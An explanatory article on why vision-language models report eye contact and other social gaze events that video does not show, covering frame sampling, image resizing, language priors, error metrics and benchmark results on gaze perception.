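# Eye contact and other social events that vision-language models report but video does not show

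## How a model turns video into statements about people

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input and answers in text. It can describe who did what in a clip, but some of its descriptions include events that the footage does not show. For example, a model might write "they make eye contact" about a clip in which a parent looks at a child while the child looks at a toy. The description correctly implies that the parent is looking at the child, but eye contact also requires the child to look back.

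*Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts* (Shi and Choo, 2025) reports a similar error. The study had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe 25 YouTube videos of parents and children in five-second segments. For one video, the output repeatedly described the child as "looking at the parent" when the child was plainly focused on a toy airplane. The output did not use the words "eye contact", but a reader who knew that the parent was watching the child would infer it. The accuracy of gaze descriptions averaged about 86% per video and was 50% in the worst video.

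### From footage to text

The first step is to sample frames from the video. Video usually runs at 24 or more frames per second, and a VLM seldom receives all of them. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, uses two frames per second for the open model Qwen3-VL and one per second for GPT-5. For InternVL3.5, it uses 32 evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video.

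Suppose the child does glance up at the parent, for half a second. At one frame per second, there is an even chance that a frame shows the glance. At two frames per second, one frame shows it, and at 24, twelve do. If 32 frames have to cover a five-minute video, they are more than nine seconds apart, and the chance of catching the glance is about one in nineteen. Sparse sampling can therefore miss real eye contact. It can also contribute to false reports of eye contact, because a lone frame may show the child's eyes passing across the parent's face on the way to something else. The single-frame benchmark in *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) excludes frames near the start and end of gaze events because people may be shifting their gaze at those moments.

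Denser sampling helps with fast events. For *FastBench*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a VLM draft 16,702 questions about rapid action. They discarded those the model could answer at two frames per second, and further checks, ending with review by human experts, left 306. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL went from 32.9% correct at two frames per second to 44.6% at 24. Selecting questions this way favours a large effect, and the gain levelled off because a model can take in only a limited amount of input, so dense new frames displace older ones. Sparse sampling also explains only some of the errors. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,208 short clips of young children with other people. On multiple-choice questions about what happened at a given moment, median accuracy was about 44% for actions shorter than a second and still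 only about 60% for actions of five seconds or more, which span several frames even at Gemini's default rate. Some recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model revisits parts of the video and adjusts frame rate and resolution to the question.

Software then shrinks the frames. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a study of video reasoning, allows at most 401,408 pixels per frame, about a fifth of the 2,073,600 in a full-HD frame. Huynh and colleagues limited the longer side to 512 pixels, which leaves about a fourteenth. The table shows how large one eye would be under both settings, using an assumed starting size meant to represent a person filmed from some distance.

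| Setting | Full-HD frame becomes | An eye of 30 × 12 pixels becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No resizing | 1920 × 1080 | 30 × 12 |
| At most 401,408 pixels | about 845 × 475 | about 13 × 5 |
| Longer side at most 512 pixels | 512 × 288 | about 8 × 3 |

The position of the iris within the eye shows the direction of gaze, and the iris would be around five pixels wide in the second row and three in the third.

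The resized frame goes to a visual encoder, a neural network that cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each, summarising what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture. Many systems then merge neighbouring patches into one token, a language model's unit of input. In *SpatialStack* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, patches are 14 pixels wide and each token covers a block of two by two, or 28 × 28 pixels. The 13 × 5 eye would fill less than a tenth of such a block and share it with brow, cheek and nose. Other systems compress frames more; Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for some models. If 70 tokens divided a full-HD picture evenly, each would cover a square about 172 pixels wide, large enough for a whole head in many shots.

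An encoder can still learn to preserve a detail as small as gaze, because a token is not an average of its pixels. *GazeCoT* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why it often does not. Models learn mostly from internet captions that rarely mention fine detail. Many systems also cut a large image into tiles, for example of 384 × 384 pixels, and encode each tile separately, so a face and the thing it is turned towards can end up in different tiles. Resolution is probably not the main cause, at least in clear pictures. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) ruled it out as the explanation for the gap between models and humans on the study's photographs, and found that the models relied on the direction of the head rather than the eyes.

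A third component, the projection, converts the encoder's output into the format of the language model's own word tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout, with a vision encoder, a small network called the "merger", and a large language model. For video, Qwen3-VL adds timestamps as text, so the language model receives one long sequence of image tokens, timestamps and the user's question. That sequence contains no explicit list of the people present or where each is looking, unless a developer adds one.

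Finally the model writes its answer one token at a time. With V for the visual tokens, Q for the question and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y₁ … yₙ | V, Q) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, V, Q).

Each new word depends on the footage, the question and the words already written. After "the child looked at the", the word "parent" is a likely continuation in text about families, whatever the frames contain. This expectation from text is called the language prior, and it has the most influence where the visual tokens carry little information about the detail being described. Researchers estimate its strength with a blind baseline, in which they give the model the same question without the image or video. Ye and colleagues illustrate the prior's effect with a still image of an adult and a child who are busy with different things. When the gaze information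 is lost, the model's answer is that the adult is actively supervising the child. The question also affects the answer. Shi and Choo prompted the model for a gaze target for both people in every segment, so it had to name one even where the frames did not make the target clear. In the basic pipeline, no later step checks the finished sentence against the video.

### Inventions, misreadings, mix-ups and omissions

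Research on such errors predates today's VLMs. *Models See Hallucinations* (Liu and Wan, 2023) defined a factual error in a video caption as text that contradicts the video or describes something that does not appear in it. Three graduate students checked 6,552 sentences from the captioning systems of the time and found errors in 57.0% of them. That rate is a poor guide to current models, but the breakdown is still instructive. The kinds of error varied a good deal with the kind of video. In videos of everyday activities, 38.3% of the errors were wrong actions and 25.6% were wrong details about people, such as gender or age. In cooking videos, 92.7% of the errors concerned objects.

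An event hallucination is a model's statement that something happened in a video when the footage does not show it. The term is narrower than Liu and Wan's "factual error" and excludes mistakes such as a wrong shirt colour. Event hallucinations have several possible causes, which call for different remedies.

The model may report an event that the video does not show at all. Huynh and colleagues included clips to test for this, such as one in which a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere, without reaching or changing posture. If the model answers that the child responds, nothing in the clip supports that answer.

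The model may misread a cue that is visible in the video. For example, it may report that a child is looking at the parent when the child's head points towards the parent but the eyes are on the toy. Shi and Choo found a simpler case in which the model mistook writing for eating.

A model may attribute a real event to the wrong person. In two of Shi and Choo's videos, the model repeatedly attributed child-like sounds to the wrong speaker, particularly when the parent imitated the child's babbling. The equivalent visual error would be reporting that the parent picked up a cup when the child did.

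A model may also leave an event out, as when Gemini missed someone clearly passing a tray in another of the videos. An omission is not a hallucination, because it adds no false statement, but omissions are very common. When Huynh and colleagues asked models for free descriptions of their clips, the best model, GPT-5 mini, recovered 43.8% of the details that human annotators had recorded, and no other model reached 22%.

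These kinds of error are not always easy to separate. If a child picks up a cup and the model writes that the parent did, it has reported an event that did not occur and missed one that did, so one confusion of identity counts as two errors. It is also often impossible to tell an invention from a misreading using the text alone. A false "they look at each other" could come from misreading the direction of a head or from an expectation that parents and children look at each other.

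### What counts as eye contact

Everyday language is loose about gaze, and benchmarks have had to be stricter. Looking at a person, which benchmarks abbreviate as LAH, means that one person's gaze falls on another's head, whether or not the other looks back: a father watches his daughter draw. Eye contact, or mutual gaze, means that two people look at each other: the daughter looks up and meets his eyes. Benchmarks label it LAEO, for "looking at each other". In terms of the one-way relation,

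LAEO(A, B) = LAH(A → B) and LAH(B → A),

so one wrong judgement about one person is enough to turn a one-sided look into eye contact. That is what happened to the parent and the child with the toy.

Shared attention means that two people look at the same target. Two strangers on a platform who both watch the departure board share attention, even if neither is aware of the other. Joint attention also requires coordination, as when a child looks at a toy, looks to the parent, and looks back at the toy once the parent has followed the child's gaze. Huynh and colleagues describe it as a combination of cues, in which the gaze, the pointing and the partner's responding look can each be identified alone, but the social act exists only when they occur together. A single frame can show two people looking at each other or at the same toy, but it cannot show that one look was a response to the other.

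Wang and colleagues turned the first three relations into questions of the form "Are the two people in the image looking at each other?", with coordinates to mark which heads they meant. Human annotations supply the right answers. Joint attention is harder to settle this way. When Shi and Choo asked three speech-language pathologists to mark where a child's joint attention was strong or poor, the pathologists' agreement was low (an alpha of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model's answer about joint attention may therefore differ from one expert's judgment but match another's.

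### Counting the errors

Once a question has a yes-or-no answer, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Model reports the event | Model does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Event present | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Event absent | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the event in which the model reports it. Precision is the share of reported events that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the model reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The positive prediction rate is the share of all cases in which the model reports the event, correctly or not.

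Two imaginary models process the same 100 clips, half of which show eye contact. Model A finds 45 of the 50 real cases and reports 25 false ones. Model B finds 25 real cases and reports 5 false ones.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 50% | 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 64% | 83% |
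| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 50% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Positive prediction rate | (TP + FP) / all cases | 70% | 30% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but where there were 50 instances of eye contact, Model A reports 70 and Model B reports 30. A model overestimates when it reports more events than occurred. It reports TP + FP events, and TP + FN events occurred, so it overestimates exactly when its false positives outnumber its false negatives. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show which is more common. Shi and Choo's 86% accuracy for gaze therefore doesn't separate reports of looks that didn't happen from looks that the model missed.

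F1 can also mislead, so precision and recall have to be read separately. On a balanced test, a program that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.67. In Wang and colleagues' single-frame test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored lower than that on shared attention in one dataset, with an F1 of 0.63. The model was not necessarily guessing, since Model B has the same F1 and is right 70% of the time.

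When a model describes a clip freely, nobody can list everything that did not happen in it, so there are no true negatives to count and researchers cannot calculate a false positive rate. They can still measure precision and recall, though a study may measure only one of them. Liu and Wan, for example, chose to judge whether captions were correct but not whether they were complete.

The proportion of real events in the test also matters. Wang and colleagues balanced their classes because the original data were heavily lopsided, as real footage usually is. Suppose eye contact occurs in 50 of 1,000 clips and Model B keeps its recall of 50% and its false positive rate of 10%. Model B, which was cautious on the balanced test, now reports eye contact in 120 clips, more than twice the true number. Only 25 of those reports are correct, a precision of 21%, yet its accuracy has risen to 88%.

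## How often models report eye contact that is absent

The most detailed figures on false reports of eye contact come from EyeVLM, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. It tests models on single frames taken from video, so its results show only how well they judge still pictures of two people. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reported eye contact for about 41% of the pairs who were not making it. Stronger models do better, but their published scores give only an upper limit on their false positive rates.

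### Frames, labels and questions

EyeVLM takes its social questions from two video collections. VideoAttentionTarget has 1,331 clips from 50 shows on YouTube, and ChildPlay has 401 short videos of children playing with other children and adults. In both, annotators drew boxes around people's heads and marked the point in the picture where each person was looking. They did not label eye contact, so *MTGS* (Gupta, Tafasca and colleagues, 2024) derived that label from the gaze points.

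Gupta and colleagues counted A as looking at B if A's gaze point fell inside B's head box. If B's gaze point also fell inside A's head box, they counted the two as looking at each other. They counted two people as sharing attention if both gaze points fell inside the same third person's head box. The original annotators had covered only some of the people in each frame, so Gupta and colleagues ran a head detector to find the others and checked the results by hand. Without that step, the data would have left out looks at anyone who had no head box.

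"Eye contact" in EyeVLM means that each person's gaze lands on the other's head, so a look at someone's hat counts. The gaze points also have no depth, so when a child watches a ball pass in front of her mother's face, her gaze point can fall inside the box around her mother's head. Some answers scored as wrong are probably correct, because the frame was mislabelled.

A more serious problem is that the shared-attention label covers only attention to a person's head, whereas the prompt asks whether two people are looking towards the same object or person. Two children watching the same toy fit the prompt but not the label. If the negatives include such a pair, a correct yes would be counted as a false positive.

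Eye contact is rare in both collections. VideoAttentionTarget has about 13,000 pairs with eye contact and 461,000 without, so 2.7% of the labelled pairs are positive. ChildPlay has about 7,000 with and 351,000 without, or 2.0% positive. This is partly because a person can make eye contact with only one other person at a time. In a room of n people, at most one pair in n − 1 can make eye contact at once, so six people can form at most three such pairs out of fifteen.

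Wang and colleagues balanced their test by drawing as many negatives as positives. They kept every third frame, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and dropped small heads and the moments around a gaze shift. That left 3,748 eye-contact questions from VideoAttentionTarget and 852 from ChildPlay. There are fewer distinct cases, because each real case of eye contact appears in two questions, once with the two people in each order. The 1,874 positive questions from VideoAttentionTarget cover 937 cases.

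The model answers each question with a probability between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as yes. The answers are only meaningful if the model can find a head from its coordinates, so Wang and colleagues tested that separately with 958 boxes, half of them around a head and half not. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 94% of the heads. It also reported a head in roughly 18% of the boxes without one, mostly those close to someone's head. In a crowded frame, some of its answers about gaze may therefore be about a person next to the intended one.

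### Scores without task-specific training

Wang and colleagues tested the models zero-shot, without extra training for the task. Each query to a closed model costs money, so they tested those models on a subset of 1,000 questions per task from VideoAttentionTarget, half of them positive. The table gives F1 scores on that subset. MTGS, developed by Gupta and colleagues, is a specialist gaze model, trained only to estimate where people look. The bottom row is a program that answers yes to every question.

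| Model | Eye contact | Looking at a person | Shared attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS (specialist, newer version) | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.817 |
| ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.717 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.832 | 0.690 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.804 | 0.706 | 0.628 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.767 | 0.694 | 0.655 |
| Always yes | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

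On eye contact, ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking comes close to the specialist. Its lead over Gemini means little, since Gemini leads on the other two tasks and Wang and colleagues consider the two models' results comparable.

Every VLM in the table scores higher on eye contact than on looking at a person, even though eye contact requires two correct judgements about gaze and a one-way look requires only one. This is probably because two faces turned towards each other make a conspicuous pattern, which a model can recognise without working out where either person is looking. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to point to where a person was looking. On VideoAttentionTarget, Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 38.5 degrees on average, compared with 11.0 for MTGS. An error that large would often put the gaze on the wrong person, yet the same model does reasonably well on eye contact. Wang and colleagues suggest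 that VLMs draw on what they have learned from text about social situations, but say this still needs testing.

Scores on ChildPlay are lower for most models. On eye contact in its full balanced set, the open VLMs scored between 0.769 and 0.791, and MTGS scored 0.862. Qwen3-VL-8B fell below the always-yes program on both of the other tasks, with 0.648 for looking at a person and 0.520 for shared attention. The smaller version of Gaze-LLE, another specialist, scored 0.692 on eye contact in ChildPlay, below all three open VLMs. The closed models answered no questions from ChildPlay, so their scores cover people on shows and are little evidence of how they would perform on children at play.

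### Later models

OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since. The closest test of these models is *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in November. One of its nine tasks is a yes-or-no question about whether a given person is looking at the camera. The task also uses single images and requires a judgement about only one person.

| Model | Accuracy, looking at the camera |
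|---|---|
| LookAnything (trained for gaze tasks) | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 82.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 70.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.3% |

The question set appears to contain about 450 frames of first-person video, so each score near the top has a margin of error of three or four percentage points either way. This makes the first five models hard to tell apart. Gemini-3.7-Flash is barely ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much older model. Tang and colleagues also trained a version of their model on the questions without the pictures, and it scored 59.3%.

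These results suggest that recent progress on this skill has been slow. They are accuracies, so they don't show whether the remaining errors come from reporting eye contact that is absent or missing eye contact that is present. Newer models also remain far from specialist performance at locating what a person is looking at, according to *OmniGF* (2026), which tested VLMs up to Gemini-3.6-Flash.

### How often the answer is yes

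Wang and colleagues published both F1 and the positive prediction rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, so readers can see which errors the model makes. On the full balanced set from VideoAttentionTarget, the model answered yes to 66.8% of the eye-contact questions, although only half of the pairs were making eye contact.

The false positive rate follows in a few steps. Write each cell of the error table as a share of all questions, and let PPR stand for the positive prediction rate. Then TP + FP = PPR, and TP + FN = 0.5 because half the cases are real. The formula for F1 becomes

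F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2TP / (PPR + 0.5),

and therefore

TP = F1 × (PPR + 0.5) / 2.

The model said yes to about 770 of the 1,874 questions without eye contact, a false positive rate of 41%, and to about 1,740 of the 1,874 with it, a recall of 93%. These rates follow from the model's F1 score (0.794), the share of questions it answered yes (0.668) and the share with eye contact (0.5). True positives were 0.794 × (0.668 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.464 of all questions, so recall is 0.464 / 0.5. The remaining yes answers, 0.668 − 0.464 = 0.204 of all questions, were false positives, so the false positive rate is 0.204 / 0.5.

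Wang and colleagues put the same questions to two blind baselines, Qwen3-VL-8B itself and the text-only language model Qwen3-8B, which received the prompt and the head coordinates but no picture. They also reported average precision, which measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to real cases than to the others, regardless of the threshold for answering yes. On a balanced test, random answers score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published F1 scores and yes rates by the method above.

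| Question | Model and input | F1 | Average precision | Says yes | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | Qwen3-VL-8B with the frame | 0.794 | 0.731 | 66.8% | 93% | 41% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B, no frame | 0.690 | 0.533 | 91.0% | 97% | 85% |
| | Qwen3-8B, text only | 0.048 | 0.493 | 5.8% | 3% | 9% |
| Looking at a person | Qwen3-VL-8B with the frame | 0.699 | 0.661 | 54.7% | 73% | 36% |
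| | Qwen3-VL-8B, no frame | 0.660 | 0.512 | 90.2% | 93% | 88% |
| | Qwen3-8B, text only | 0.026 | 0.503 | 1.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Shared attention | Qwen3-VL-8B with the frame | 0.630 | 0.537 | 69.4% | 75% | 64% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B, no frame | 0.532 | 0.494 | 58.6% | 58% | 59% |
| | Qwen3-8B, text only | 0.513 | 0.537 | 39.0% | 46% | 32% |

Without an image, neither the VLM nor the text-only model can determine whether two people are making eye contact, and both have an average precision near 0.5. The VLM answers yes nine times in ten, while the text-only model almost always answers no. The VLM's tendency to answer yes is enough to give it an F1 of 0.690. The comparison doesn't show where this tendency comes from, but language alone doesn't make a model answer yes.

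With the picture, the false positive rate for eye contact falls from 85% to 41%, while recall falls by only about four points. Some of the remaining false reports may come from the same tendency to answer yes, and some from misreading the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that models relied on the direction of the head in photographs. A model that did the same with video would report eye contact between two people who face each other, even while one of them looks down at a phone.

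Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about eye contact are also inconsistent with its answers about one-way looks. In any pair without eye contact, at least one person is not looking at the other. If the model reported eye contact only when it detected a look in both directions, each false report of eye contact would require it to detect at least one look that isn't there. It makes that mistake 36% of the time, so its false positive rate for eye contact should be at most 36%, and probably well below that, but the actual rate is 41%. The pairs in the two tests differ, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence. However, recall shows a similar inconsistency, since the model recognises 93% of real eye contact and only 73% of real one-way looks. It seems to judge mutual gaze from a single impression of the scene.

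The picture makes hardly any difference on shared attention. It raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the average precision of 0.537 is the same as the text-only model's. The 64% false positive rate mostly reflects how often the model answers yes. It is also the least reliable figure in the table because the prompt does not match the label.

For the closed models, the published results include F1 but no yes rates. F1 still limits how high the false positive rate can be. On a balanced test, with recall r and false positive rate f,

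F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), so f = 2r / F1 − r − 1.

The false positive rate f is highest when recall is perfect, where it equals 2 / F1 − 2. For eye contact, that is at most 28% for ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking and 35% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, so both report absent eye contact less often than Qwen3-VL-8B does. If each model has as many false positives as misses, the rates are 12% and 15%. The rates could also be close to zero, but then both models would miss more than a fifth of real eye contact.

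### A test in which the model missed most eye contact

A VLM can also underreport eye contact. In *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings*, Kosmydel, Gajewski and Białek (2026) filmed infants and caregivers at play with one camera on each person. They gave Meta's Llama-4 a pair of frames from the same instant and asked about mutual gaze, again on a balanced test set. Precision was 0.686 and recall 0.369. These figures imply that Llama-4 reported mutual gaze in about 27% of cases, although it was present in half. The model missed nearly two thirds of the cases with mutual gaze and reported it in about 17% of the cases without it.

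For joint attention, precision was 0.586 and recall 0.635, which implies a false positive rate of about 45%. Kosmydel and colleagues say the model over-reports social events in some contexts and misses them in others.

The two-camera layout may explain the low recall. Neither camera is positioned to show two people facing each other, so the footage largely lacks the conspicuous pattern that both helps and misleads models in EyeVLM. To answer correctly, the model has to work out where the cameras stand and combine two separate views. But the model, the prompt and the footage all differ from EyeVLM's, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. A low false positive rate also does not mean good performance. Kosmydel and colleagues' specialist system found 91.5% of real mutual gaze and was right far more often overall, yet its precision of 0.752 implies a false positive rate of about 30%, higher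 than Llama-4's.

### When eye contact is rare

In ordinary footage, where eye contact is rare, precision drops, as it did for the imaginary Model B. If a share π of pairs make eye contact, the precision of a model's reports is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The next table applies this to Qwen3-VL-8B's rates on single frames (r = 93%, f = 41%). The values are calculated assuming that these rates stay the same as eye contact becomes rarer. The last row uses the share of eye contact in VideoAttentionTarget before balancing.

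| Real cases per 1,000 pairs | Found | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 464 | 204 | 69% |
| 300 | 278 | 286 | 49% |
| 100 | 93 | 368 | 20% |
| 27 | 25 | 398 | 6% |

When one pair in ten makes eye contact, the model reports eye contact in about 46% of pairs, and only one in five of those reports is right. The number of reports barely falls as eye contact becomes rarer, because most of them are false positives. For half the reports to be right when one pair in ten makes eye contact, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 10%. ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking would come close if it errs at the same rate on pairs with and without eye contact. Its recall would then be 88% and its false positive rate 12%, and about 45% of its reports would be right.

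The rarity of eye contact also affects how general models compare with specialist ones. Gupta and colleagues tested the original MTGS on all labelled pairs, without balancing, and its F1 for eye contact was about 0.55 on VideoAttentionTarget and 0.44 on ChildPlay. The newer version scores 0.895 and 0.862 on EyeVLM's balanced questions. The versions and the choice of frames differ, so rarity is not the only reason for the gap. An F1 of 0.55 is still respectable, because if eye contact is as rare in the test clips as in the whole collection (2.7%), reaching that score requires a false positive rate below about 5%. Qwen3-VL-8B would score about 0.11 on the same mix if its error rates stayed the same. The balanced test, where Qwen3-VL-8B scores 0.794 and the newer MTGS 0.895, therefore greatly understates how much they would differ on unselected footage.

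### Why the rates may not carry over

Balancing the numbers of cases with and without eye contact does not by itself change the false positive rate, which depends only on the cases without it. The rate does depend on how hard those cases are. In a crowd scene, most pairs are strangers who face different ways, and a model can dismiss them easily. In a conversation between two people, a typical case without eye contact is a moment when one of them glances at a cup while their heads still face each other. Gupta and colleagues note that looks at people in ChildPlay mostly come from a supervising adult watching a child, and that eye contact is limited. Such footage contains many one-sided looks that a model could mistake for eye contact. The share of cases with real eye contact also varies, and two people who are talking may make eye contact far more than 10% of the time.

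EyeVLM excludes small heads and gaze shifts. A whole recording includes these harder frames, so error rates on complete footage could well be higher. Qwen3-VL-8B outputs a probability, so a user could set the threshold above 0.5, which would remove some false reports but also some correct ones. The 41% comes from one fairly small model answering one prompt, a direct question about a marked pair. A model that describes a clip in its own words may not mention gaze at all.

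The largest uncertainty is how error rates on single frames carry over to video. Suppose a model judges five frames of a clip separately and reports eye contact if it detects it in any one of them. If its errors were independent, a false positive rate of 41% per frame would become 93% per clip. If it required a majority of frames instead, the rate would fall to 33%. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because the people hold much the same pose, so the true figures would be closer to 41% under both rules. VLMs that process several frames together don't follow either rule, and they may process each frame at lower resolution.

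Results from specialist models suggest that extra frames help only a little on average. When Gupta and colleagues gave MTGS five frames instead of one, its F1 for eye contact across four video collections rose from 0.599 to 0.603. The extra frames did help in particular cases, such as a blink that the single-frame version mistook for a lowered gaze. Wang and colleagues also expect that video alone would not close the gap between VLMs and specialist models. A test on moving footage would need labels for the moments that EyeVLM removes, and some now exist. In *Gaze World Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) marked 6,204 gaze shifts in VideoAttentionTarget and ChildPlay, each with a steady look at one target, a brief transition and a steady look at another.

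## Reading gaze from the head instead of the eyes

Where a person is looking depends on the direction of the head and on how far the eyes have turned within it. As angles in the horizontal plane,

gaze direction = head direction + eye rotation.

A model that infers gaze from head direction ignores eye rotation, so it reports eye contact whenever two heads face each other. A small eye movement is enough to make this wrong. From a metre away, a head 20 centimetres wide spans about 11 degrees. If a girl faces her father at that distance and turns her eyes just over 6 degrees to one side without moving her head, she is no longer looking at him.

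The best evidence that VLMs read gaze from the head instead of the eyes comes from controlled photographs by Zhang and colleagues. The photographs show one person looking at objects, so applying the result to eye contact in video is an inference.

Suppose a father turns his head and eyes towards his daughter across a table. They make eye contact only if she looks back at him. A model that judges gaze only from head direction would answer as follows.

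| Daughter's head | Daughter's eyes | Eye contact? | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards her father | On her father | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Towards her father | On her plate | No | Yes | False report |
| Towards the window | On her father | Yes | No | Miss |
| Towards the window | On the window | No | No | Correct |

Which error is more common depends partly on how people sit. Across a table, people's heads tend to stay facing each other while their eyes drop to a plate or a phone, so the model would report too much eye contact. Two people side by side on a sofa may exchange glances without fully turning their heads, so it would report too little. False reports of eye contact become more likely when both people's eyes can wander instead of just one person's. When two heads face each other, each person may or may not be looking at the other, and only one of the four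 combinations is eye contact.

### The photographs

The study first appeared as a preprint, *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). It used 900 photographs of a woman at a table with two to four objects, and the task was to identify the object she was looking at. Of 111 VLMs, 94 did no better than chance. Guessing would score about 42%, and a model needed roughly 45% to count as better than chance. The 65 human participants got 91% right. A short conference paper on the same photographs, *Can Vision Language Models Follow Human Gaze?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), reports that 91 models, not 94, did no better than chance, possibly because it dropped unintelligible answers that the preprint counted as wrong. The final version, published in the ACL Findings in July 2026, again reports 94 models, but lists 59 human participants, who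 got 89% right.

In the preprint, the idea that VLMs judge gaze from head direction was only a hypothesis. People did worse on photographs taken from the side, where the eyes are harder to read. The five VLMs examined closely in the preprint showed no significant drop in performance, as one would expect if they were not using the eyes.

For the final version, the researchers tested this idea with 1,360 new photographs of a man looking at objects. In the "natural" photographs he turned his head however he liked. In the "congruent" ones his head and eyes pointed at the same object. In the "incongruent" ones he kept his head still and moved his eyes to the other objects, so the photographs in a series differ only in the eyes. Five VLMs answered a multiple-choice question about each photograph 16 times, with different wording.

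The table shows accuracy on the natural photographs from the final version. The human participants saw only the 900 earlier photographs, which the researchers consider about equally hard.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE (specialist) | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
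| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The other two VLMs, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternLM-XComposer2, scored in the same range. With four objects on the table, all five scored only a few points above chance.

### When only the eyes move

GPT-5.2 was right on 45% of the congruent photographs and 28% of the incongruent ones. In 58% of the series in which only the eyes changed, it gave the same answer every time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In half of those cases (29% of all series), the answer was the object that the head faced. GPT-5.2 therefore makes little use of the eyes, but it also reads the head poorly. It got more than half of the congruent photographs wrong, even though the direction of the head is enough to answer them correctly.

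The drop from 45% to 28% is close to what a model that ignored the eyes completely would show. Suppose such a model is right with probability c when head and eyes agree. With n objects on the table, each head position gives one congruent photograph and n − 1 incongruent ones. In each incongruent photograph the eyes are on a different one of the remaining objects, and the model picks one of those objects with probability 1 − c. On average it is therefore right 1 − c times per head position. If scenes with two, three and four objects are equally common, there are 20 incongruent photographs for every 9 head positions, so

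incongruent accuracy = 9(1 − c) / 20.

With c = 45% this gives 25%, only three points below GPT-5.2's actual score. Guessing would give 30%.

All five VLMs did worse when the head and eyes pointed in different directions, but they differed in how much they relied on the head. Zhang and colleagues classify GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B as relying on the head alone. GPT-4o and InternLM-XComposer2 relied mainly on the head, but their answers shifted somewhat as the eyes moved further from it. GPT-5.2 thus relied on the head more than the older GPT-4o did. GLM-4.6V-Flash did not clearly fit any category.

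The human participants saw no photographs in which the head and eyes were deliberately pointed in different directions, so the study does not show how much a misleading head direction would reduce people's accuracy. It would probably have some effect. *Measuring and modeling the perception of natural and unconstrained gaze* (2016) describes the Wollaston illusion, in which the same pair of eyes seems to look in a different direction when pasted into a differently turned head. Using the head is therefore reasonable, since the eyes show direction only relative to it, but the VLMs give the eyes too little weight.

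### Other explanations for the low scores

Trouble matching the names in the answer options to the objects does not seem to explain most of the models' errors. Listing the objects from left to right in the prompt raised accuracy by only 2 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for GPT-4o, and made no significant difference for the other three models. Misunderstanding the task does not seem to explain the errors either, since instructions to find the eyes and trace the line of sight hardly helped.

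Low resolution does not explain the gap, because people also saw their photographs at 448 × 448 pixels and got most of them right. On a sample of 100 photographs, GPT-5.2 scored 39% at that size, 34% at 896 × 896 and 39% at 1024 × 1024. The margin of error at the larger sizes is about nine points, so higher resolution might help modestly, but not enough to bring the model near human accuracy.

The models were told to answer with a letter and that they did not need to report any reasoning, so a model that works through the picture in writing might do better. The main photographs also show only one man, though scores were similar on the earlier set, which shows two women.

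### Training data or architecture

Accuracy did not rise with size across the 111 models, and the preprint took this as a sign of a fundamental limit in the architecture. The final version suggests training data as the cause instead. Pictures with clearly visible eyes are rare in that data, and the head usually points at whatever the person is looking at, so training does little to teach a model to tell gaze direction from head direction.

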